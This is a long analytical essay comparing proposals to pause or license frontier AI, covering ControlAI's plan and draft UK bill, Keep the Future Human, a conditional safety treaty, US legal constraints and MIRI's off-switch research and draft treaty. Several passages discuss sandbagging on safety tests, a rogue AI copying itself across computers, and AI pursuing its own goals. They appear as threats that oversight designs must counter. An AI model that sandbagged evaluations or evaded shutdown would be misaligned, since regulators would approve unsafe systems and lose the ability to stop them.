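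Under the plan, an AI Safety Board could order a shutdown at any stage, and in an emergency the developer or the data center would have to carry it out. One reader worried that they would be slow to act because switching off a popular model would cost them a lot of money. The reader suggested letting the regulator switch off models itself and allowing companies to sue if it did so needlessly. The plan also calls for controls built into the chips, which could give the regulator that ability, but these were still prototypes.

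In March 2025, ControlAI recommended the same licenses to the White House in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). It suggested a bipartisan commission like the one that regulates the US stock market, possibly paid for by fees from AI companies. The commission's experts would have to judge a safety case for a kind of system that its own developers do not fully understand, which is harder than counting FLOP.

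### Inspectors, a shared laboratory and the reasons to join

Phase 1 would add two international bodies. One of them, the International AI Safety Commission, would work much like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would monitor each country's stock of chips and check that every member had a licensing system and enforced the safety rules. Countries would also monitor one another and impose sanctions on violators.

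Inspectors could start without new technology by limiting the total computing power of each data center. Miotti compared this to the "breakout time" in nuclear arms control, the time a country would need to build a weapon after deciding to cheat. If the agreement forbade runs of 10^27 FLOP and limited each site to 20,000 chips, a full site used as in the earlier examples would need about four years for a forbidden run. Even if its owner smuggled in another 20,000 chips, the run would take two years, and inspectors would have that long to notice.

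Someone trying to cheat could instead split the training run among a hundred small sites. Miotti replied that this is inefficient, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the internet is much slower than the cables inside a data center. One reader worried that inspectors who monitor large buildings cannot detect improvements in algorithms, and Miotti shared this worry to some extent. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, the four years in the example would shrink to about five months, so the size limit would have to fall as algorithms improved.

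The other body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would be the reward for joining. It would be a joint laboratory, something like the particle physics center CERN, allowed to do more advanced research than any private company. Member countries would receive its results once the laboratory had shown they were safe.

The interviewer asked Miotti why a country such as Nigeria should expect to benefit when the most valuable discoveries could often also serve as weapons. Miotti agreed that an AI that is very good at biology could help someone create a new disease, even if the AI never acted on its own. GUARD might therefore share some results only with member governments and keep others inside the laboratory. That is sensible for safety, but it makes the reward uncertain, because a country would have to give up its own research now in return for whatever a foreign-dominated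 laboratory later decided to share.

Under Phase 2, the halt could end once scientists can measure intelligence as reliably as engineers measure pressure. Regulators could then find the level at which AI becomes uncontrollable and set the limit some distance below it. The halt would last at least 20 years, and nobody knows whether such a science is possible in that time.

### Attacking the plan on purpose

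In June 2025, ControlAI and Apart Research, which organizes short research contests, invited people to red-team the plan, or look for weaknesses in it. One participant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, reviewed all six Phase 0 policies. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* summarizes his findings. He thought several definitions were vague, the rules about AI abilities were technically unsound, the licensing system was unfair, and the plan was unprepared for rare, extreme events.

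His reviewer singled out two problems. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In the imaginary run above, the comparison with remote workers at step 5 is valid only if the model is trying. If the model held back, the regulator would approve a system it should have refused. The compute limits avoid this weakness because inspectors can count chips whether or not the model cooperates, which is a good reason to keep a FLOP threshold even though it is a crude measure of danger.

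The other problem is that countries have too little reason to sign the Phase 0 treaty, which would commit them to common limits on AI development. The plan wouldn't create GUARD until Phase 1, so the first countries to sign would accept the restrictions well before they saw any reward. ControlAI could address this by starting the laboratory earlier or by giving early members a larger say in running it.

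Giftson T recommended supervising chips from manufacture onward and imposing a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analyzing them catch up. Even with these measures, he did not think anyone could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A contest entry like this can expose gaps in a plan, but it cannot test whether companies would obey the rules or whether inspectors would catch violations.

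### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out how to get these policies adopted. The first step is to write policies against superintelligence. The second is to inform everyone involved in democratic decisions, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a position. ControlAI encourages anyone to do the same in their own country. It hopes that a few countries will pass laws first and then press for a treaty.

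ControlAI's campaign began with British lawmakers. In less than three months, more than 20 supported it publicly, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. By December 2025 the number had passed 100, including a former defense secretary and a former minister for AI, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be more sympathetic than the rest, so the share who supported the campaign after one may overstate support among lawmakers generally. The statement they support, in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but does not mention a ban or a 20-year period.

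The campaign's most concrete result is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can defeat or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who developed one, intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for life. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

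The draft also targets the steps that lead to superintelligence:

- Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, where they know, why.
- Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons and other dangerous technology on its own.
- Automated AI research would be a crime with the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence.

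The last of these is stricter in one respect than what Miotti described in 2024, when he said the plan would not cover AI that designs chips. The draft bill covers such AI if it works without a person approving its goals and methods at each important stage.

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the bill on September 8, 2026. The government had already declined to support it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted that bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help. It also said that Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce a similar bill in the United States, where it seemed unlikely to get far under a president and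 Congress that favored rapid AI development. Sobel has also proposed an amendment to create a British "kill switch" for AI.

By the autumn of 2026, the Direct Institutional Plan had won over many individual lawmakers but no government. Even a British law would leave American and Chinese companies free to continue elsewhere. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* makes the same complaint about a ban on new data centers in one country, calling it "unilateral disarmament". ControlAI's own bill would also bind only one country, though it would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. A country that bans data centers gives up many ordinary uses of AI, while one that bans only superintelligence gives up very little if Miotti is right that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it.

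### Keep the Future Human: the United States stops first

Under ControlAI's plan, many countries would pass similar laws. Aguirre (2025), who runs the Future of Life Institute, suggests in the March essay *Keep the Future Human* that one country could start. The essay proposes a combination of limits on computing power, a standard way to count it, strict legal liability for the developers of the most dangerous systems, and safety standards that rise with the risk.

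His example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* limits training runs to 10^27 FLOP and running systems to 10^20 operations a second. The second limit covers finished models, which most other plans did not limit. Reaching it would take around 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples, working at full speed.

The US government would first ask companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit. TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, so the last group is small if read literally, but American export rules already cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. At the same time, the government would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that "the US pause may be lifted should they choose not to comply". Later steps add American licensing, an international agency,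 export controls on countries that stay out and a way to change the limits.

This starts as a unilateral pause and becomes a conditional one. The United States risks the 0 in the table only until it finds out what the others will do. The limit also made the first step easier. Outside estimates in early 2025 put the largest known training runs below 10^27 FLOP, so companies would have had to cancel future plans but not current work. However, a cluster of 200,000 chips could reach the limit in under five months, and the longer Washington waited, the more companies would have to give up.

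A first move that gives up little may not persuade anyone. A country whose largest runs were still well below 10^27 could welcome the American pause, catch up to the limit and only then decide whether to respect it. Until then, the threat to restart has little force. Aguirre's plan would work better if the United States set a deadline for an answer and, in the meantime, asked for something it could check, such as a declaration of large chip clusters.

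Chips might eventually enforce some of the limits. Keep the Future Human describes hardware that performs a fixed amount of computation and then needs new permission to continue. Whoever controls the permission can turn a model off by refusing to renew that permission. Other chips could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power used in a training run. Both methods would verify compliance better than satellite photographs, but enough chips would first need these features, and countries would have to trust whoever issued the permissions.

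### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The treaty would also set a compute threshold, but the most advanced projects, those above it, could continue under close supervision. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

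The three audits cover different failures. A model could pass every safety test while its developer's security is so poor that criminals could steal it, and even excellent security would not stop a chief executive from ignoring the safety team. In Coordinated Pausing, GovAI's 2023 scheme, only a model's dangerous abilities triggered the halt.

The treaty would be easier to join than ControlAI's, because a government would at first give up only some control over inspections. It also depends heavily on the meaning of "unacceptable". *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the proposal, cites as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate that frequency from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data for the chance that a new AI model will escape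 control, so institutes in two countries could study the same model and disagree about whether to stop it.

Waiting for an audit also revives the 2023 disagreement about timing. The institutes would be in place before the crisis, which answers the complaint that governments would start negotiating too late. But a model could pass the audit by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and the treaty would then have fewer other defenses than ControlAI's plan.

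| | A Narrow Path | Keep the Future Human (example) | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the halt? | Laws that apply at once; a model also stops if it breaks a rule | A US decision to stop runs above 10^27 FLOP | Audits that find unacceptable risk |
| Who takes part? | Individual countries first, then as many as possible | The United States first, then other countries with AI developers | Developers above a compute threshold in member countries |
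| How do others check? | Licenses, customer records, limits on data centers, inspectors | Standard counting of compute, later controls in chips | Audits of models, security and management |
| What happens to violators? | Lost licenses, deleted models, prosecution; sanctions on countries | Export controls and legal liability; chips could refuse to run | The institutes can order a pause |
| When does it end? | After at least 20 years, once scientists can predict what AI will do | When the US lifts it because others refuse, or when the parties change the limit | When the institutes accept the risk |

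All three plans are least developed on what to do if a powerful country breaks the rules. Sanctions might deter a small country but not the United States or China, and a safety institute cannot make either of them obey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later draft treaty, centres on those two countries for that reason.

### What the US Constitution would allow

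Most of the leading companies are American, so any of these plans would eventually have to withstand legal challenges in American courts. The first difficulty is that the president cannot create a full licensing system alone. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that such a system "would almost certainly require new legislation". It lists existing laws that might provide some of the authority needed, including the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers. President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act in a 2023 executive order to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office.

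Aguirre's first step avoids this problem by asking companies to stop, but they could refuse. If the president ordered them to stop, they could cite *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court said that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance. Export controls have a firmer legal basis, and in 2026 they were enough to take two of Anthropic's finished models off the market for several weeks. A general ban on training inside the United States would stretch existing law much further.

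Congress has broader authority because the Constitution lets it regulate commerce between states and with other countries, which clearly covers an AI model sold across the country. The more serious obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. An AI licence could be a prior restraint if training or releasing a model counts as speech, which the courts have not settled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

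The closest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s, the US government required a license to export encryption software, and it counted posting the software online as export. A federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein* (1999) that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. A third, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

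By that reasoning, a license for large training runs is the easiest part of these plans to defend, because it depends on the number of operations, regardless of what the model might later output. A ban on publishing a model's weights would be harder to defend, especially if officials objected to the information the model could provide. A ban on publishing better training algorithms would be hardest, since it would stop researchers from sharing ideas. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government did persuade a judge to block an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after others published similar information.

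ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs is somewhere in between. It restricts how researchers work, much as safety rules restrict experiments with dangerous viruses, but leaves them free to publish what they learn. That would probably help the rule in court, though published algorithms would still weaken the compute limits.

The regulator's procedures matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required licensing boards to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. If courts applied these rules to AI, a regulator could not leave an application unanswered for a year. ControlAI's brief would let the regulator forbid a model from using outside networks if it "deems the degree or scope unsafe by design". A company would argue that this gives officials too much discretion. An order to delete a model worth billions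 of dollars would raise questions about due process and compensation.

An international pause made by treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The Supreme Court decided in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that an international court's ruling does not automatically bind American courts. If the Existential Risk Observatory's network of institutes ordered an American company to stop training, the company could probably ignore the order unless Congress had already passed a law to enforce it.

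## 2025: a plan for an international off switch, and a draft treaty

Neither a licensing commission nor a network of safety institutes can make the United States or China stop developing AI if its government wants to continue. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent much of 2025 on that problem. MIRI was founded in 2000 to work on the technical problem of making smarter-than-human AI safe, and began to shift toward policy in 2023. Its policy researchers believe that companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that human extinction is the default outcome.

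### The ability to halt and the decision to halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposed an "off switch" for AI, meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Barnett and Scher want the switch built and then used to impose a halt, but their main request to governments in May 2025 was only to "preserve the option to halt", because they accepted that most of the world did not yet think a halt was necessary.

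Suppose an AI disaster in 2028 persuades the United States and China to stop development. They can start closing sites within days if they have already traced chip sales, trained inspectors and passed the necessary laws. If they have done none of this, they must first find the chips, while developers keep working and some owners hide their chips. The preparations are also useful to people who do not expect extinction, because a government that can locate and shut down a data center can use that power against terrorists or a hostile state's hackers.

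The switch could have several settings, from stopping one escaped model to halting all frontier development for decades. Barnett and Scher divide a full halt into three stages:

1. In an emergency, governments shut down whatever is causing immediate harm.
2. A short pause of months or years gives them time to negotiate and to build a system of inspection. The United States might start this stage alone if its lead were large enough, which would also show other countries that it took the danger seriously.
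3. A long moratorium lasts until researchers can justify confidence that development will not end in catastrophe.

The agenda is mostly a list of about 400 research questions, and the design of the switch is one of them. Barnett and Scher do not settle whether the US government, the UN Security Council or a group of countries should control it, or when to use it. The timing matters because a false alarm would be expensive and a late decision might be useless.

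The distinction between building the switch and ordering a halt may reassure opponents less than MIRI hopes. A company that expects to lose billions in a halt has a reason to oppose anything that makes one easier to order. Other critics find the idea too timid. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the book's website has a model treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft treaty does not recommend keeping the option of a halt open while development continues. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become any clearer before it is too late.

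### Four scenarios, three of them rejected

Barnett and Scher compare the off switch with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and rate each on four dangers.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
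| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

**US national project.** The US government takes charge of AI development, as it did with the atomic bomb, and tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. It then uses the resulting military or economic power to stop rival projects. Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail: the US loses its lead, terrorists or rogue states obtain the technology, a rival starts a war, the chips or methods prove inadequate, the AI pursues goals of its own, the AI does not give the US a decisive advantage, or someone uses the AI to seize power at home. Any one of these would defeat the project. As a hypothetical example, if the project had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each failure, and the chances were independent, it would avoid all seven only about 21 percent of the time. In reality, the failures are connected. Barnett and Scher's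 main objection is that people in a race have time to solve only the easiest safety problems.

**Light touch.** Governments leave the important decisions to companies, as they mostly did in 2025. This brings economic benefits fastest and alarms China least. Barnett and Scher reject it because companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies, and because competition discourages caution. They doubt some supporters' hope that AI will improve defenses as quickly as weapons, since a new disease may be much easier to make than to stop. They also do not think this scenario can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI affects the balance of military power.

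**Threat of sabotage.** The United States and China each threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects if they go too far, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with missiles. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed a version of this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in March 2025. It works only if each country can detect and disable a dangerous project before it succeeds. It would be difficult to set a security standard for companies that keeps out terrorists but still lets a rival government look in. Even if the two countries stopped fearing each other, they might still build a dangerous system for profit.

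The ratings favor the off switch partly because they describe it after governments have agreed to it. Getting them to agree is the hard part, which the agenda lists only as a drawback, "difficult to implement". Multiplying probabilities as above would also lower the odds of an off switch, since governments would have to agree, find the chips, detect cheating and keep the arrangement going for decades. Barnett and Scher's case is strongest if superintelligence is very difficult to control, because then winning the race does not help the winner. Someone who expects control to be fairly easy has much less reason to reject the other three scenarios.

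### What the switch would consist of

In July, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed the tools that governments would need. They start with three capacities:

- **Restricting training** prevents developers from creating more capable models, for example through a compute threshold.
- **Restricting post-training** prevents them from making a finished model more dangerous with further training, which can take much less computing power.
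- **Restricting inference**, the running of a finished model, prevents people from using it for attacks or for automated AI research.

Which of these a government needs depends on when it acts. If nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, limits on training may be enough. Once one exists, the government also has to control who runs it and for what purpose, which requires much closer surveillance.

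Barnett and colleagues sort the tools into six groups and rate how ready each tool is. The table shows examples from the top and bottom of their scale.

| Group | What it would restrict | No technical obstacle | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Hidden clusters | Shipment records; inspections of data centers | Chips that securely report their location |
| Chip manufacturing | The supply of new chips | Watching for new factories; verifiably closing existing ones | Checking that new chips contain built-in controls |
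| Monitoring of computing | Forbidden training and use | Compute thresholds; controls at data centers | Controls inside chips; limits on home computers |
| Monitoring of developers | Secret projects and undisclosed abilities | Mandatory reports; outside tests; whistleblowers; spying | AI systems that audit developers |
| Limits on spread | Theft and public release of dangerous models | Restricted access; limits on publishing weights | Models that run only on approved hardware or resist retraining |
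| Research | Better algorithms | Tracking key researchers; instructing AI models not to help | None |

The top rating covers only whether the technology is ready. A government could already track AI researchers with existing tools, but its courts and voters might not let it. Some essential items are in the middle, including the protection of model weights from theft. The plans that Barnett and colleagues examined include ControlAI's and Aguirre's, and most of them also depend on at least one tool from the last column. Barnett and colleagues conclude that governments should start tracking chips soon, because doing so will become harder.

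They add a separate list for emergencies. If a rogue AI is running in a few data centers, somebody can cut the power. If it has copied itself to many personal computers, they are not sure that anyone could stop it. They suggest further research into ideas such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. These measures would themselves do enormous damage, which is a good argument for acting before a model can spread.

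Another proposal in the same paper is to stop making AI chips altogether. The world has only dozens of highly advanced chip factories, and they are large, costly and fragile, so rival countries could easily see whether production had stopped. The proposal would become less effective the longer countries waited, because a ban on new chips would not affect chips already in use. In 2025, forecasters expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

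### The November draft: a council of two

MIRI's most complete design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which it published in November 2025. The draft has fifteen articles, with notes on the treaties that inspired them.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council could act only when both agreed, and either could veto a decision by the Coalition Technical Body. This body's staff would keep the chip records, coordinate inspections and update the rules. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

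Other countries would join partly because the United States and China wanted them to, and partly because only members could buy AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, is a difficult case because China does not recognize it as a state. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

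The treaty on the book's website has a council of fifteen seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold one, and member countries would elect the other ten. A majority of the council could order a surprise inspection. Under the November draft, such an inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A council of two is probably easier to negotiate, and neither power is likely to let a majority of other countries send inspectors to its military sites. But the veto would let the two countries most able to build superintelligence avoid surprise inspections.

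### Two limits on training

The draft would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 could go ahead under supervision, and smaller runs would need no permission.

A company planning a supervised run would report it in advance, with all its code and an estimate of the FLOP it would use, and let the technical staff examine its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. The company could use only training methods from an approved list, and the technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The staff could also make exceptions, even above the upper limit, for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

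Miotti's 2023 treaty had the same upper limit, but it would have required governments to take GPT-4 out of use. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models, but developers could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers had published the weights, so a ban on using them would have been unenforceable. MIRI also closed a loophole in Miotti's treaty, which counted only 32-bit operations. Its draft counts either 16-bit equivalents or the total number of operations in whatever format the developer uses, whichever is higher.

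MIRI's researchers would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that. They set the upper limit on training compute slightly below the amount used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They call their numbers guesses that would need more study.

### How many chips reach 10^24 FLOP?

The draft measures computing power in units of one NVIDIA H100, a chip that can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. If a training run uses half that capacity, each chip contributes roughly 10^15 operations a second. A thousand chips then perform 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^24 in a million seconds, or just under 12 days.

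| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP (supervision) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |

The draft assumes a fast but realistic computing speed. With the slower 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization assumed in the earlier examples, a thousand H100s would need 29 days. NVIDIA's B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a thousand of them would reach the limit in about five days under the draft's assumptions.

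The table shows why the draft would require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of that size could reach the supervised range within a week but would need two years for a forbidden run. Few hobbyists would be affected at first, but more people will own that much computing power as chips improve. A standard server with eight B200s already exceeds the threshold.

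### Finding the chips and watching them

Governments would have 120 days to locate every cluster above that size and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. Members would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center.

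The timetable in an appendix to the draft follows the arithmetic above. Authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100, about when a cluster of each size could finish a forbidden run. Registering the smallest clusters would take until the second year, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in the treaty itself.

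Satellites can find the biggest sites from their buildings, heat and power lines. Inspectors might also visit aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, to make sure nobody had turned one into a data center. To find clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips, they would rely more on sales records, interviews and informers. The draft estimates that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips.

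Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data than inference did, so inspectors could replace fast connections with slow ones and still let a company run its existing models. They could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. MIRI expected controls inside the chips that could resist a government's attempts at tampering to take another two to five years. (Researchers looked much more closely at verification in 2026.)

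### Restricting research

The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips today would take 333 next year and 12 after four years, which is below the threshold for declaring a cluster. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

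The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on spreading a training run across many small sites and on improving AI chips. The technical staff would classify each project as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would supervise controlled research and prohibit banned research, including teaching, funding or publishing it. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or weather and climate models, would remain legal.

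To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. MIRI estimates that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. It points to a center, founded in 1994, that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills.

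This is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce. A few people with ordinary computers can work on a new idea, and MIRI admits that a small secret effort might escape notice. In the United States, the ban on publishing would also face First Amendment objections.

### Inspections, whistleblowers and force

A country that suspected a secret project could ask for a "challenge inspection". If the council agreed, the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country could be inspected this way at most 20 times a year. The United States and China would also keep using their own satellites and spies, and no member could interfere with another's lawful monitoring.

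Whistleblowers could expose secret projects that satellites miss. Members would have to protect them and their families from retaliation, offer them asylum and disregard any secrecy contract that would have kept them quiet. MIRI thinks people working on a secret project might come forward because they feared superintelligence themselves. They are more likely to do so in a country where they can contact a journalist or leave than in one that watches its scientists closely.

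A country under suspicion would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat was gone. Other members would agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it would still risk attack if it resumed dangerous work.

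The precedents MIRI cites include the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. In both cases, nuclear-armed states attacked a state without nuclear weapons. The council would review each strike afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

### What would end the ban

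The agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests that leaders might lift the restrictions once safety researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree on methods for controlling superintelligence, and strong safeguards exist against misuse and theft. Development could then continue in an internationally monitored project. Since the council can change the agreement only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force.

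In October 2025, a month before the draft appeared, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to remain in place until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

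The institute's 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4. The new statement called for a ban on AI that did not yet exist and replaced the time limit with two conditions. People who would never agree on a FLOP threshold could sign it, but it did not define consensus, specify who would measure public support or explain how to stop a company in the meantime. MIRI's draft has the thresholds and inspectors that the statement lacks, but it does not require public approval, so a council of two governments could lift the ban even if their citizens objected.

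Neither document promises a quick end to the halt. MIRI says that a five-year halt might greatly reduce the danger but might also be too short, so it wants an agreement that could last for decades. Some people at AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research. MIRI doesn't rule this out but considers it a gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and systems that can may already be dangerous.

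### What must be true first

MIRI stresses political will above the other preconditions, and says it does not exist. In mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government feared superintelligence enough to stop, and Trump's remark about brakes in September 2026 suggests that the American government's position had not changed. MIRI answers that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. That is a reason to have a draft treaty ready, but it does not make a crisis more likely or ensure that leaders will respond to one with a treaty.

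The draft also depends on technical conditions that may not last. Dangerous models must still need thousands of specialized chips, governments must not yet have built large secret data centers, and existing models must be too weak to do much AI research themselves. In August 2025 MIRI judged that models probably were too weak, so its draft concentrates on controlling training. By June 2026, however, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code, so a government that adopted the draft at the end of 2026 would probably need to control inference as well. The draft describes this as more invasive and perhaps impossible to do reliably.

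MIRI does not expect countries to sign the whole agreement at once. It sketches a gradual start, which it calls hypothetical:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. Each begins tracking its own chips.
2. They set up a secure line between senior officials, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs.
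3. They test inspection methods together while they negotiate limits.
4. The full agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work on safety, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence carefully, if it has solved those problems.

The first two steps would start to build an off switch, and both countries would gain something from them even if they never reached the fourth. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's later scenario, also begins with a deal between the two countries.

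### Objections and replies

According to the draft, an agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It might also help authoritarian governments. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it thinks racing to superintelligence is worse.

One objection is that a long halt could delay medical discoveries and economic growth. MIRI replies that people could keep using existing models and that specialized AI could go on improving. This would preserve many of the benefits, though probably not those that would come from much better general systems. MIRI's main argument is that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far more than any other industry would accept. The draft cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent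 or more, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave lower odds, and someone who puts the danger at one in 10,000 could reasonably decide that a halt would give up too much.

**Authoritarian rule.** Officials would track chips, question scientists and decide what people may study, and a government could turn those powers against its critics. MIRI replies that the alternative is more dangerous, because superintelligence might give unrivaled power to as few as one to ten people at a private company. It proposes narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the agenda argues that a switch that countries build together is less likely to lead to tyranny than one imposed by a single victorious country. That seems right, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in as medium for both the off switch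 and the light-touch approach, so their comparison does not favor a halt on this one danger.

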